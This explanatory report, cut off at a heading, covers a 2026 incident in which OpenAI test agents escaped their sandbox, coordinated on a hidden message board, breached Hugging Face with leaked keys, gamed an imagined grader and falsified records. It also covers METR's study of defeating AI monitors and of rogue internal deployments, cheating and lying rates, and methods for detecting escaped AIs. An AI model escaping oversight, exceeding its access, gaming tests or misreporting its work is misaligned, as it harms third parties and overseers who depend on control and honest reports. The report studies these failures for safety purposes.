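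On 26 May, agents got online through the service. At around the same time, an internal team observed forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. OpenAI doesn't say what the team did next. Agents also published material on Hugging Face that day, using login keys that other people had accidentally exposed. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this to the July breach.

A month later, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator control of the package service. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was probing its research network. The staff who investigated traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the package service both as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the test.

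The agents continued for another week, until their traffic overloaded the package service and took it down late on 4 July. The Morris worm was discovered in much the same way in 1988. While restoring the service on 5 July, responders found that an intruder had administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt it and blocked the weaknesses they had found. Staff had identified the message board eight days earlier, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about it or understand why it mattered. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

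The repair lasted only hours. The earliest test runs that independent investigators examined began at about 21:00 universal time on 7 July. An agent reached an outside website through the rebuilt service at 00:06 on 8 July.

Deleting the old messages also did not undo anything the research prototype might have learned. OpenAI had trained it during the weeks when the message board and the internet connection were available. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the prototype and found that the model had probed its surroundings more and more as it trained. Training had rewarded some of this probing because it helped the model complete tasks. Defenders don't face this problem with an ordinary worm, because its copies don't learn to look for the same openings.

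### Inside Hugging Face

Once online, the agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to their tests. On 10 July, one of them found 14 working login keys that Hugging Face users had exposed, and it shared them on a new message board. Early on 11 July, the same agent obtained confidential data from one of Hugging Face's servers. That afternoon, agents began running their own commands on the company's computers. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

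According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers and downloaded four private collections of source code. They also collected keys to the company's private network and internal messaging system. Hugging Face later compiled a timeline of about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seem to relate to ExploitGym and a similar test.

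Hugging Face detected the intrusion with some help from AI. A language model sorts the company's security alerts, and the company spotted the break-in when several signals fitted together (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The disclosure, published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week", so it was probably on Monday 13 July. The last action in the reconstruction came at 14:14 that day, after the security team had cut off access and about 58 hours after the first leak of confidential data.

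Hugging Face could have responded more quickly. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by an Italian IT firm, explains that several layers of Hugging Face's security raised alerts during the attack, but the system ranked them too low, so nobody put them together in time. Rob T. Lee, who helped write a post-mortem of the breach, adds in an article for SANS, a security training institute, that each of the agents' early probes was too minor on its own to prompt an investigation. Hugging Face has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

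Hugging Face fixed the flaws, replaced the stolen keys and rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. According to Lee, it rebuilt so much because the agents had scattered code from the test around its systems, and responders couldn't tell this code from real malware. The agents were also using a customer's rented environment at Modal, a cloud provider, as a base, so Hugging Face asked Modal to shut them out of it.

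The first commercial models Hugging Face tried to use in its investigation refused to analyse the attack, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that directed the copying in Anthropic's test with imitation devices. The defenders needed open weights in this case, although open weights usually worry people who want AI sealed off.

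Hugging Face could tell that the intruders were AI agents, but it didn't know whose they were. It reported the breach to law enforcement and said publicly that the model behind the agents might be a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one with none.

### How OpenAI found out

On 17 July, the day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected any of OpenAI's data.

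Hugging Face had locked the agents out, but they were still running, and on 19 July some of them were breaking into OpenAI's own research systems. Agents from a second research model, from the same family as OpenAI's later model Astra, found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control of the package service. At 12:03 that day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual account activity.

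Staff began to stop the test runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. That would be a quick response to most human intruders, but in that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took full control of a machine underneath the test environment.

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face login keys among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two because an intruder had taken them. The two companies compared their findings and realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced this the next day.

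Shutting everything down took longer. On 20 July, responders disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the prototype's model family. They then found another, little-used version of the model and shut it down on 29 July. There is no sign that this version was doing anything wrong, but OpenAI needed nine days after making the connection to find it, even though the company owned the computers and had the records.

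The main delays were as follows.

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Agents first get online through the package service (26 May) | OpenAI connects its models to the breach (20 July) | 55 days |
| Agents get online again (8 July) | OpenAI connects its models to the breach (20 July) | 12 days |
| Hugging Face's server leaks confidential data (11 July) | Hugging Face cuts off access (13 July) | about 2.4 days |
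| Hugging Face cuts off access (13 July) | OpenAI connects its models to the breach (20 July) | 7 days |
| OpenAI receives an alert (19 July) | Staff begin stopping the test runs (19 July) | about 5.5 hours |

The 12-day figure is the fairest measure of how long OpenAI took to recognise the July escape. The 55-day figure doesn't measure this, because OpenAI's staff noticed parts of the earlier activity but failed to act on them effectively. Both 12 days and 2.4 days are shorter than the 14-day median in Mandiant's investigations of ordinary break-ins, but much longer than the time a model needed to make each new copy of itself in Palisade's laboratory test, which was less than an hour.

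### Where the accounts disagree

Most of the disagreements over dates are minor. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference in August, dates OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face to 16 July. OpenAI's technical report gives 17 July. Hugging Face's timeline, as noze summarises it, has agents running commands in the environment hosted by Modal at 04:01 on 9 July, about four and a half hours before the first such event in OpenAI's table.

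Estimates of the breach's length also vary because they cover different periods. Lee says the intrusion ran for about four days, which covers the whole campaign from 9 July. Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* quotes Hugging Face's figure of roughly two and a half days, which covers only the time inside Hugging Face's infrastructure.

A more important difference between the accounts concerns who discovered the breach. Hugging Face deserves the credit for detecting the attack, but a reader of OpenAI's 21 July statement could easily conclude that OpenAI had caught its agents attacking Hugging Face. The statement described the attack on Hugging Face's servers and then added that OpenAI's own security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The August report makes clear that the alert on 19 July came from later activity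 inside OpenAI, and that at first nobody there had reason to connect it with Hugging Face. OpenAI found the link while following up a different problem.

For the first month, outsiders also had to rely mainly on Hugging Face for details of the breach. Fortune (2026) contrasted the company's 23-page report in late July with the seven bullet points OpenAI published alongside it.

### What the agents were trying to do

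OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Greenblatt had both taken part in the 2024 discussion about whether anyone could get rid of escaped AIs. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the new message board between 8 and 13 July. They sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The research prototype accounted for about 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest.

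OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and only a small minority of them took part in the attack. But the researchers counted 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of them took part.

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete as intended. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks in the test have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the right answers without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic grader would check their records and fail them for cheating. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this grader worked.

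OpenAI had not set up any such check. The agents could have had full marks by handing in the answers they already had.

The agents often recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that refused to join because it judged the activity malicious and another that vetoed a plan to email a researcher under false pretences. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did so. This case gives little reason to hope that some copies of a model would report the others.

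#### How much they hid

The agents concealed some of their actions. They often reasoned about how to get past automatic security checks at both companies, and a few gave harmful uploads innocent-looking descriptions. The agents also scrambled much of the data they sent. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets they had taken, and investigators had to unscramble the data to find the rest.

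The agents also developed ways to falsify the records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the records they examined. All of these were small, obvious trials aimed at the imaginary grader. The researchers found only rare, weak signs that agents were trying to avoid detection by people.

#### The limits of the inquiry

The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. The company limited their review to the period from 26 June to 13 July and had the right to remove non-public information from their report, though they state that the report discloses any removal important to their conclusions. Nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later. They did not examine how OpenAI had handled the warnings, so the account of the missed signals in May and June is OpenAI's own. That account is more believable because it is unflattering, but nobody outside the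 company has confirmed it.

The investigators also had about 1,300 records to read, most of them extremely long, and gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They caught it making mistakes and adopting the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed. The finding that agents rarely tried to hide from people depends heavily on these readings. It is probably right, since so much of the agents' behaviour was conspicuous, but it isn't a firm basis for predicting how other models will behave.

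At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the message board stopped at once, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. The stoppage remains unexplained, though the investigators suspect that an outside process ended the agents' runs. The attack had already lost much of its strength when Hugging Face cut off access about 37 hours later, so nobody knows how the clean-up would have gone against the full group.

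### Evidence for noticing, and for evading

People who think somebody would notice an escaped AI can point to Hugging Face, which noticed the agents within days and removed them, despite having no warning from OpenAI and facing an unfamiliar kind of attacker. The agents were easier to notice because they averaged more than 160 recorded actions an hour over the whole campaign. A slower attack might have attracted less attention but would also have achieved less.

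OpenAI was able to stop the agents once it understood what they were doing, because the models were running on its computers. It also says that the monitoring system it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This system checks the models' written reasoning, as well as their actions, for signs of trouble. At the time of the breach, OpenAI used such monitoring mainly on models that its own staff used for coding, and much less on research tests. The claim is plausible because these agents wrote so openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI tested the system on an incident it already understood, and a model that expected people to read its reasoning might write more carefully.

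People who think an AI could evade the people overseeing it can cite OpenAI's experience. Staff saw forbidden internet access in May. In June they found the message board and let the test continue, and in July they discovered a break-in and restarted testing two days later. Few companies should be better at recognising a misbehaving AI, but detection still depended on someone at OpenAI noticing the warning signs and understanding them, and each time nobody understood enough.

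The agents' lack of interest in hiding from people weakens the first argument and strengthens the second. Hugging Face caught intruders making thousands of actions a day, which is little evidence that it would catch a patient one. OpenAI failed to recognise the danger from these noisy agents, and stealthier ones would presumably have given it fewer clues.

Even so, OpenAI's failures came mostly from poor judgement and had little to do with the agents' cunning. People received the warnings, so a simple rule that staff must stop any test in which an agent gets online without permission could have ended this one on 27 June, without any improvement in detection. Other developers could easily adopt such a rule, although they would have to put up with false alarms and interrupted research.

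The week between 13 and 20 July is harder to dismiss. Hugging Face had done about as much as can be expected of a victim by noticing the agents and removing them from its own systems, but they remained active elsewhere. Its investigation had found the network name of OpenAI's package service, a clue to the agents' origin, yet the two companies made the connection only after OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the stolen keys. An AI running on hardware it had rented or stolen would have had no developer to contact the victim, and it could have moved on to another target with weaker security.

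Another question is who would make a developer act. Schneier, a well-known security expert, asked why the authorities weren't prosecuting OpenAI under the US computer crime law, and how the case differed from the Morris worm, which was also an experiment that got out. One difference is that Morris wrote his program to spread to other people's computers, while OpenAI had assigned its agents targets inside a test. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, was conciliatory in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), praising OpenAI's cooperation and arguing that companies should work on AI safety openly and together.

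### What the breach did not test

Neither OpenAI's report nor the independent inquiry describes any agent copying a model's weights out of the company. The models ran on OpenAI's computers, and the agents operated other people's machines remotely, much as the SolarWinds intruders had. The agents left behind small programs, some of which, according to noze, could restart themselves on eleven of Hugging Face's machines. But these programs relied on instructions from the agents and could not have continued the attack for long without them. The case therefore provides no evidence about whether an escaped model could find hardware to run on, pay for it, or survive an attempt to remove it.

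OpenAI had also deliberately weakened the models' safeguards. In preliminary experiments afterwards, it ran models on ExploitGym with the instructions and software of its public products, and found that this could reduce how often they broke into other systems by more than a hundredfold. But a company that launches tens of thousands of agents at once could still end up with a few that misbehave, and a single agent started the message board that hundreds of others used.

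The breach did not test an air gap either, because the package service gave the agents an indirect connection to the outside. They found flaws in the service that its manufacturer hadn't known about. Without any connection, they could not have reached Hugging Face over the network, however skilled they were, so the case does little to show that sealing off is useless against a capable hacker. It is a good reason to think that a seal with one convenient exception may not hold, and that developers should plan for the exception to fail. OpenAI later removed the package service from its test environment, months before it took the training of its most advanced models offline.

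### Other escapes from tests in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face was the most serious case OpenAI had found by late July. During the same incident, agents also used exposed login details to get into four accounts on four other services, and agents in other tests had accessed a few more. Wijk and colleagues also mention reports that other companies' agents had set up improvised message boards, citing an incident report by the UK's AI Security Institute. Agents can set up a message board without leaving their test environment, though OpenAI's agents used theirs to share ways of getting out.

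OpenAI found the extra accounts while reviewing its models' activity after the breach, then began telling the services' owners. It doesn't say that any of the owners had already noticed the accounts.

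## METR's 2026 review of whether AI could run unnoticed inside its developer

The best place for an AI to find more computing power is inside its own developer. The developer has the chips, and its agents already work on the same networks, often with the permissions of the staff who use them. A rogue deployment there would not need to send anything over the internet. Unauthorised copies could keep running even if the developer completely cut its data centre off from the outside world, so sealing it off would not fully solve the problem of AI running out of control.

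Only the developer can see an AI running inside the company, and its staff may miss it because they are used to AI agents starting jobs and using expensive chips all day. If the AI broke into a stranger's server instead, the owner, an internet provider or a security firm might notice something odd. Removing the AI from inside the developer should be much easier than removing Conficker was, though, because the company owns the machines and keeps the records.

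### What METR examined

METR studied this danger in its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026 and covering February and March. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and gave it unpublished information, including how their staff used agents. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, who later investigated the Hugging Face breach, led the study.

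According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside these companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment. But they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going once the company made shutting it down a high priority.

80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video presented by the podcast host Rob Wiblin, sorts the evidence into motive, means and opportunity. Wiblin says that models now have all three at all four companies. That is a little stronger than METR's own wording, which included "plausibly".

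### A motive without ambition

An AI could start a rogue deployment without wanting freedom. Training rewards a model for completing its task, or for convincing the grader that it has, and extra chips would help it do either because its computing power is usually limited.

METR found that agents often cheated when tasks were hard. When METR made one programming task difficult enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. Another model, asked to make a program run faster, tampered with the test that timed it. Some models also tried to hide the cheating from the user.

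One of Wiblin's examples comes closest to a rogue deployment. Opus 4.6 was told to do a job using an older model, GPT-3.5, but the account it was given had no credit left. It noted that the scorer would check only the results, searched online for a free AI model and used that instead. The stakes were trivial, but to finish the job the model had obtained computing resources that nobody had approved.

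The companies' published cheating rates are mostly well below 80%, because models cheat that often only when a task is very hard or impossible. But OpenAI reported in the system card for GPT-5.5, its document on the model's abilities and risks, that the model lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, up from 7% for the previous model.

METR also collected incidents from public documents and the companies' private reports, and gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of bad behaviour. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. If an agent starts a deployment only to finish a task, the deployment might well end with the task, which makes it less frightening than the self-sustaining population in METR's 2024 scenario. It could still do damage, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face largely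 to find out how a test would be graded.

### Good at engineering, bad at hiding

The agents were already impressive at software engineering, completing almost all of METR's software tasks, including some that would take a professional 10 or 20 hours. When progress was easy to check, as in finding security flaws or rebuilding an existing program, they finished projects that take human experts days or weeks.

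The agents did much worse at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. A METR researcher wrote 32 strategies for getting around Anthropic's monitoring, half of them effective and half not, and Anthropic's best internal models scored close to chance at telling which were which. With only 32 strategies, the test could have missed a modest ability, but recognising a good plan is usually easier than inventing one. When agents tried sabotage themselves, they gave incoherent justifications and sometimes drew the monitor's attention to what they were doing.

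AIs also showed poor judgement in ordinary business. Claude Opus 4.7 received $5,000, four days of internet access and an instruction to make as much money as possible. In four runs it made nothing. Another organisation, Andon Labs, put an AI in charge of a shop in San Francisco. The AI ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and listed them as merchandise, and its scheduling mistakes closed the shop for three days.

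80,000 Hours gives a convincing explanation for this uneven record. Agents do best when they can try something, quickly see whether it worked and try again. An agent hiding from its developer can't safely practise like that, because one failed attempt may expose it. It also has to keep its access and set up backup copies without leaving an odd entry in the network logs or the bill.

That protection is weaker when a model can practise somewhere its developer isn't paying attention. The research prototype behind most of the July breach had trained for weeks with access to a forbidden message board and internet connection.

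### Three weeks inside Anthropic

To examine opportunity, METR placed its researcher David Rein inside Anthropic for three weeks. He had access to internal systems and acted as a Claude model that had turned against the company, to test whether Anthropic's monitoring software would catch severe misbehaviour by its agents.

Rein defeated the monitors with modest effort, but METR concluded that they would have caught him almost immediately if they had also been reading his notes and brainstorming. The most advanced models had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so a model would have to plan its evasion in text that the monitors could read. METR therefore judged that the models of early 2026 would find it very hard to do what Rein had done.

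This conclusion depends on how the models worked at the time. METR had design information showing that none of them could reason at length without writing the reasoning down, and the companies said they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look readable. A company that changed either practice would lose some of this protection.

Rein thought the monitoring would probably miss any particular rogue action. But a model would have to take many actions to achieve anything meaningful, and he expected Anthropic to catch it within days, or weeks at most. If a monitor has an independent 5% chance of catching each action, it will more likely than not have caught the model by the fourteenth action, and the chance reaches about 95% after 60 actions. If a flaw in the monitor hides one action, however, it will probably hide the next one too, and the chance of catching the model will rise much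 more slowly.

In the meantime, the model might have enough hardware to run about one copy of a leading model. It might also make preparations for later sabotage, though Anthropic would probably find and undo most of them afterwards.

In May 2026, an agent at Anthropic or OpenAI would have found it harder to take the weights out of the company than to run inside it without permission, because both companies required two people to approve access to the weights. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, and 80,000 Hours knew of no such protection at Meta.

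Wiblin adds his own worry that companies generally use their own models as monitors. If a company suspects a model of sabotage, it has little reason to trust the same model to report it. One sensible check is to plant examples of bad behaviour and see whether the monitor flags them, but companies weren't yet doing this at scale because most didn't regard collusion between models as a current problem.

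### Noticing and investigating

Agents could start a rogue deployment without the company noticing but couldn't keep it hidden from an investigation, because detection and investigation are very different tasks for the defender. To detect a rogue deployment, staff or software must pick one suspicious event out of an enormous amount of innocent activity, without knowing that there is anything to find. If the alarm is too sensitive, people get so many false warnings that they start to ignore them.

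Investigators who already suspect something can concentrate on a few accounts or machines. They can compare the agent's transcripts with login records, cloud logs and bills, and they can tolerate many false leads. An AI trying to survive the investigation has to keep all those records consistent, because the investigators need to find only one contradiction.

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. A contractor's test environment was supposed to have no internet connection, but a setup mistake had left one open. Anthropic found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the scan had missed a fourth incident, from January, which staff discovered only in August while gathering transcripts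 to share with METR.

At least six months passed before anyone at Anthropic found the January break-in. That isn't quite a dwell time, because the model may have been inside the victim's system only briefly. But Anthropic says Claude never tried to conceal the evidence in any of the four cases. The record was available, but when people grew suspicious and began to search, they first looked in the wrong place.

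Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. At a minute each, a person would have needed more than 70 working years to read them. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. By then, Anthropic had a reason to search and knew what sort of incident to look for, which made this easier than spotting the January incident as it happened, among everything else its models were doing.

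METR's more reassuring finding therefore applies only after someone starts an investigation and takes it seriously. OpenAI's staff had alerts in June but let the test continue, and better records won't help much if people explain away the first warning.

### Low risk, for an uncomfortable reason

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The estimate covered the models Anthropic had in mid-July. One of them, known as Model 2, appeared to be stronger than anything the company sold, and it didn't plan to release it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) first argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the skills METR had found lacking in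 the spring.

METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based this judgment mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

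The last criticism is the most serious, because readers learn very little from an assessment that would come out "low" whether the risk was low or high. Anthropic itself lists a related limitation, which is that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

METR had been more comfortable in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", although it suspected that the company's tests had missed some misbehaviour. It said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That reassurance isn't available for Model 2, or for any other model that a company doesn't release.

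The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples left out of the public version. Those examples led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

### How long the weakness might last

In the spring, METR's researchers expected sturdier rogue deployments to become "substantially more plausible in the coming months", but they did not say when lasting ones might appear. They planned to repeat the four-company study later in 2026 with any company willing to take part. METR's reviews in October and November each covered a single company.

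Progress since the spring has been fast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its companion, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

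Agents were already good at well-specified tasks, so stealth and judgement won't necessarily improve at this rate. Those skills might improve more slowly because they are hard to practise and score. But companies badly want agents that can plan and notice their own mistakes, because such agents would be very valuable to customers, and the same abilities would help an agent stay hidden.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a 60% chance that some company will hand AI development over to its own model by the end of 2028. Wiblin points out that a model able to replace Anthropic's staff would also have their permissions and could make a competent plan to hide. If Clark is right, METR's main reason for calling the risk low may not hold beyond 2028. It could easily fail sooner, because a model could conceal a few copies of itself without being able to replace a whole research staff.

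Developers might not know when their models become capable of hiding. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also from METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. A company that relies on its models being too clumsy to hide needs a reliable way to measure that clumsiness, but the best evidence from the spring included a quiz with only 32 questions.

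### How the companies responded

Anthropic fixed one of the weaknesses Rein found within a day and began patching others. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. On 15 October the company announced that it had begun giving six METR staff this access, along with company hardware and desks, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

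The developer can still remove confidential details. In the November assessment, it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, arguing that this evidence could help other developers move faster. That reason may be fair, but the redactions leave outsiders with METR's conclusions and few of the facts behind them.

Anthropic told Congress that its own incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and later backed away from that explanation, according to a list of criticisms discussed by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better. The September assessment describes Claude's actions as misaligned but notes that the models never strayed from trying to solve the exercise and sometimes tried to stop it.

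OpenAI also let METR test its internal monitoring. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that the exercise uncovered several new weaknesses, and that METR estimated only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's more powerful internal agents was eligible for monitoring. OpenAI replied that it had patched every weakness affecting the safeguards it uses, but METR has not checked this. Even on the higher estimate, about 6% of that traffic was outside the monitoring system, where a rogue agent would go unnoticed.

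Some critics doubt that METR can play this role. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is too small and too close to the company. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with similar ties might have to decline an audit. METR's October review was blunt, which suggests that these ties haven't stopped it from speaking openly. Gyges also questions METR's authority, and this objection is harder to answer because Anthropic granted the access and can withdraw it. If METR's six people found a rogue deployment, they could report it but would have to rely on Anthropic to shut it down.

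## Two studies of how to find and stop an AI that has already escaped

METR's staff at Anthropic can search the company's records. Nobody has such records for the whole internet, so an AI that had already left its developer would be harder to find, and it is unclear who could stop it. In June 2026 a group of researchers studied how people could find one using mostly public information, and concluded that this was partly feasible. In November 2025 RAND, an American research institute, had studied how the United States could stop an AI that had spread around the world, and found no method likely to work reliably.

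### Finding an escaped AI from the outside

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) borrowed methods that investigators use to track spies and criminals through public records and internet data. They spent twelve weeks on the project and relied mainly on 14 interviews with specialists in security, AI and public-source investigation. Their paper came out about three weeks before Hugging Face disclosed its breach.

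The researchers profiled two kinds of AI that investigators might be looking for. One, a "power-seeking agent", leaves its developer's control and gathers computing power and money. In their invented example, an AI company changes how it rewards an agent, and the agent starts trying to avoid modification. Over several weeks, it gets extra computing power through ordinary-looking requests and copies its weights to outside cloud services. By the time staff try to isolate it, several copies are running elsewhere and covering their costs with money they earn by reporting software flaws.

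The other profile, "institutional compromise", does not require the AI to escape. An organisation gives an AI real authority, and the AI goes further than anyone intended. In an invented example, a defence ministry's supply system makes its own purchasing decisions and justifies them so plausibly that nobody looks closer until fighting starts and front-line units run short. In a small real case in December 2025, a coding agent assigned a routine repair at Amazon's cloud business instead deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

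Bollinger and colleagues list 12 signs that might reveal such systems, and rate how easily outsiders could use each one and how much they could learn from it. Six appear below, each with the profile it fits best.

| Sign | Profile | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users publish chats in which an AI deceives or disobeys them | Institutional compromise | High | High |
| An AI does far more than its task needs, or uses great skill for a trivial aim | Both | High | High |
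| A computer sends requests to companies that run advanced models | Power-seeking agent | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections or copies appear | Power-seeking agent | Low, but high with a regulator's access | High |
| Budgets and purchases drift away from stated plans | Institutional compromise | High | Medium |
| Activity continues around the clock at an inhuman pace | Both | Medium | Low |

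The most direct evidence of an escape, copies turning up on other machines, is also what outsiders are least able to see.

Only the collection of published chats has had a real trial. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, gathered more than 183,000 transcripts that users had shared between October 2025 and March 2026. It found 698 credible incidents of scheming or similar behaviour, about one in 260 transcripts, and the monthly number rose almost fivefold. This method is useful for learning how AI products misbehave, but much less so for finding an escaped AI, which may have no user to post the conversation.

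The other signs are based on the literature and on what the interviewees thought would work. One interviewee, a cybersecurity director, called watching traffic to the companies that run advanced models "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". He reasoned that an advanced model needs at least eight to sixteen specialised processors and that few companies have enough of them, so an agent that depends on such a model has to keep contacting one of those companies.

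This would catch an agent that relied on somebody else's model but miss one that ran on its own weights. The paper concedes that an agent running an open-weight model on local hardware leaves almost nothing for an outsider to see. Another interviewee played down that possibility because models on cheap hardware were "really not that smart". But the Toronto worm, described the same month, took over most of its test network with a 2025 model that fitted on a single processor rather than sixteen, although the machine wasn't a household computer.

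Of the behavioural signs that an intruder is an AI, the specialists trusted excess the most. A human intruder stops once the job is done, while an AI doesn't get tired and may disguise an entire program where a person would disguise one function. It may also use the skills of a government hacking team for something trivial. OpenAI's agents fitted this description a few weeks later, when they broke into Hugging Face largely to find out how a test would be graded. But Hugging Face could see what the agents were after only once it had found them, so this sign helps investigators recognise an intruder as an AI only after someone has noticed the intruder.

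Nobody could check these ideas against past attacks either, because security teams are busy stopping break-ins and don't normally record whether an AI took part. A software engineer the researchers interviewed thought it would be "futile" to look for differences between agents and people, since agents increasingly use the same devices and websites as everyone else. He would hunt for an escaped AI as if it were a human intruder. That seems a sensible starting point, but defenders have often taken months to find human intruders, and the same methods would probably be about as slow against an AI.

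### Ten thousand false alarms

Another interviewee, who had worked on detecting attacks, said of software that automatically flags unusual behaviour on servers, "we never really succeeded at that". People had done better by listing the signs of known threats and searching for those. Part of the reason is that when real threats are rare, false alarms can outnumber real detections, a problem that is especially severe for something as rare as an escaped AI.

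Suppose cloud companies have 10 million customer accounts in total, and escaped AIs are running 100 of them. A detector that catches 99% of the escaped AIs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent accounts would find 99 of the 100 AIs. It would also flag about 10,000 innocent accounts, so only about 1% of the roughly 10,100 alarms would be real.

At twenty minutes per alarm, checking them all would take one person about two working years, and the next scan would produce more. Staff who have opened fifty innocent accounts in a row will also start to assume that the next one is innocent. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag only one innocent account in 100,000, which is a hundred times better than the already impressive rate in the example.

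A second check helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. An equally accurate, independent test of the flagged accounts would leave 98 escaped AIs and about 10 false alarms. In practice, the two tests would make some of the same mistakes. For example, a student who leaves an AI agent running all night on a rented processor would look odd on almost any test.

AI can do some of the checking, as Claude did when Anthropic searched its transcripts for break-ins. But Anthropic had a full record of what its models had written and done, while a cloud company usually knows little about what its customers run and has good privacy reasons not to look.

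The example also assumes, in the defenders' favor, that the escaped AIs do nothing to avoid the detector and that somebody knows its accuracy, though nobody has a collection of escaped AIs to test it on. Even a scan that finds 99 out of 100 copies leaves one running, so defenders have to keep finding copies faster than the survivors make new ones. On the other hand, each real find may lead defenders to the rest through a payment record or a piece of shared software.

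### RAND's last resorts

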